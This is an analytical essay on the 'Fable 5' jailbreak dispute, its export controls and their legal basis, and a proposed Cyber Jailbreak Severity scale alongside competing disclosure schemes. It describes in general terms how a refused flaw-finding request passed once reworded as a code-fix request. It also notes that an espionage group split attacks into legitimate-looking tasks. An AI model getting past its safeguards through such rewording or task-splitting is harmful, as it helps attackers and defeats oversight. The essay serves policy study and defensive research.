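Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, to review the Amazon report. She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it at the time, and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable refused, but complied when they asked the models to fix the code instead. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

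Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. People who protect software have to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes hold, and an assistant that can't help with this is of little use to them. Moussouris therefore argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. But *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws to exploit.

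On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique identify only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it reported that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. However, every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also found the same flaws as Fable.

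About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also noted that the order left out Daybreak, an OpenAI product with similar abilities.

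The signatories have relevant expertise, but Moussouris says they had not read the Amazon report. Their general claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Other models may match Fable on the flaws in the Amazon report and still be well behind Mythos on harder ones.

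### Whether it was a jailbreak

The technique was probably a real bypass, but the published evidence suggests that what it unlocked was of little use to an attacker. Fable refused a request in one wording and did much the same work in another, which is what a bypass usually looks like. Anthropic's published rules also list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block, so at least one of the outputs seems to have gone beyond the safety margin. Moussouris and *The Once and Future Fable 3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, both say the technique was not a bypass.

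The researchers tested the technique on known and planted flaws, which made the results easy to check. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the report, so it leaves open the important question of whether the same technique would have got Fable to find new flaws, in unfamiliar software, that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose" any abilities unique to Mythos, which is a weaker claim than saying it could not have done so.

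The NSA may have had better evidence, but officials have said little about it in public. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to explain the technical evaluation behind the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

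Researchers from that centre tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act, which is possible because strong safeguards can still have a specific gap. But the quote comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and a published test report from the centre would be much better evidence.

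### The fix

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more wrongful refusals. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Moussouris was right that blocking the behaviour would hurt defenders, but wrong that nobody could block it, at least for this technique. The fix may also have done little to hinder attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests had shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The new classifier would matter only for flaws that Fable can find and Opus can't. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which is much of what the government had treated as an emergency in June.

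On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick based the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It isn't clear how much the new classifier contributed. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

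### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department had used a private letter telling a single company that it needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law covers this case. The rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. For foreigners living in the United States, the government would also have to show that letting them use Fable "releases" the technology to them. Users receive the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company might train a rival model on those answers, but the essay points out that export rules don't usually treat potential access alone as a release.

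Kessler told the House committee that letters of this kind don't require review by other departments, and that this one didn't get any. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, which is voluntary, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release.

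Few of the critics oppose all government power to block or withdraw a model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *The Once and Future Fable 3* argues that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal and deserves some deference in an emergency. Senator Mark Warner, who called for Congress to create a legal framework, told CyberScoop that restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be justified. These critics mainly wanted clear rules and evidence, and an agreed measure of severity could help provide both.

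### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
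|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
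| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with chatbots the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many attacks, only a few of which work, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker has to know enough to pick out the ones that work.

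If G, B, W and D are the four scores in the order of the table, the rules are:

initial level = 0 if G = 0

initial level = the band that contains G + B + W + D if G is above 0

final level ≥ initial level

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated informational, however broad, easy or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, assessors can't lower the initial level, but they can raise it if the scores understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon.

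The four factors multiply in practice, since the total harm depends roughly on how much each use of a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for and how many people can use it. The scores can be added because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, much like a logarithmic scale, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Multiplication also helps explain the special rule for zero gain, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. The method assumes that an extra point means about the same increase in risk on every axis, which would need testing.

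*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack counts as critical, while a jailbreak that produces a simple attack found in common tutorials counts as informational.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity can change over time. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to keep records of their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

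Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model just before then and used it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool could find. The capability gain would have been very large. If the technique worked only for that flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, which might have kept the total fairly low. But the scale lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so assessors could still have rated the jailbreak as critical.

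If a jailbroken model instead finds Log4Shell today, the jailbreak is rated informational. The model's output is the same in both cases, but attackers now gain no capability from it because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

### The Amazon bypass on the scale

The scale makes it easier to see what Anthropic and the administration actually disagreed about.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the account Fox Business reported |
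|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since weaker models can do the same | Very high, since the technique opens up Mythos's full abilities |
| Breadth | Not needed | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Perhaps medium, because the method took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not needed | High, because the request was simple |
| Likely level | Informational | High or critical |

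The severity rating in this case depends almost entirely on capability gain. Both sides could have agreed that the technique was simple and easy to discover and still placed it near opposite ends of the scale. To settle the disagreement, an independent tester would have had to use the technique on difficult, unfamiliar software and compare Fable's results with those of other public models.

Anthropic published the scale shortly after an incident that would count as informational under its rules, at least on the company's own account of the evidence. The rules may still be good, since Moussouris and the open letter had also asked what Fable added to existing tools, and CNAS had included a similar criterion in its proposal four days before Anthropic first outlined the scale. But a company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in finding that other models can do what the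 jailbroken model did. The floor prevents the company from overriding a high total, but not from scoring the capability gain as zero.

### Problems with the scale

A score can go out of date in months because the baseline changes. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a jailbreak rated critical in June might be rated informational by the following January. A score therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

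The score measures what one jailbreak adds to the tools already available, so a falling score can also be misleading. If a competitor released a model as capable as Mythos with hardly any safeguards, the score for a jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in Fable would drop to zero, even though attackers would be better off than before. The score helps a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but a government also needs to know how dangerous the available tools are altogether.

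The top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. This makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but GAO was mainly worried about what chatbots do for people with little skill. Beginners may have free access to powerful hacking tools that they don't know how to use. A jailbreak that teaches them could help them a lot without helping an expert at all, so two careful assessors might score it quite differently. Several independent teams could test the scale by scoring the same jailbreaks and seeing how often they agree.

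Many minor jailbreaks can also add up to a serious one. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, and the risks of separate jailbreaks added together, 125 jailbreaks at level 1 would be as serious as one at level 4. The real total would be lower if the jailbreaks all unlocked the same thing, and higher if each supplied a different step of an attack. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level of jailbreaks that become much more dangerous in combination, but this depends on someone noticing the combination.

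The zero rule makes this harder. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 split its attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate. If any model can do each of these tasks, each has a capability gain of zero and the scoring stops there. The gain may come from one system doing all of them quickly, so assessors would have to score the whole project as well as the individual answers.

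The scale is also designed only for cybersecurity. Capability gain would be a poor starting point for rating a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give self-harm instructions to a user in despair, because the gain would be zero if the instructions were available elsewhere.

### Other proposals

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate flaws in software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* presents the proposal as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago. But a CJS score depends on what every other tool can do at the time, whereas the basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and stays fixed.

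CNAS proposed four somewhat different axes. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, while "unlocks" covers how dangerous the content is and whether it is already available. The fourth axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent, and has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale. It seems worth including because a jailbreak that lasts through a long task could let an agent carry out an entire attack.

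CNAS also proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on several companies' models and choose a response that fits the risk. Companies would then not be judging themselves, and the tests would show directly whether a jailbreak gives users anything they couldn't get from other models. But a government agency can also be biased. In the Fable case, the administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic, and an unnamed source complained to Axios that officials saw the company's chosen expert as a "radical Democrat". Publishing the methods and results would make bias on either side easier to detect.

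*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and others, says that AI companies listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute their severity, decide how quickly to act and don't guarantee a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many of these companies, so outsiders with fewer contacts may well fare worse. A shared scale would give researchers and companies the same criteria for judging severity. It would help more if companies also had to fix jailbreaks at each level within a set time. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class.

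In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Support from an industry body makes companies more likely to use the same terms, but the conflict of interest remains because the Forum's members make the models it would rate.

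### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to attack their own models in tests, document the results, reduce any serious risks they find and report serious incidents. It also requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a model must resist expert testers.

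A voluntary code of practice helps makers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It asks for safeguards that are robust enough under deliberate attack, such as jailbreaking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, mainly on this code. Under the framework, the developer identifies and analyses its risks and decides which are acceptable. The company therefore mostly decides how much resistance to attack is enough, though the EU's regulators can challenge its judgement.
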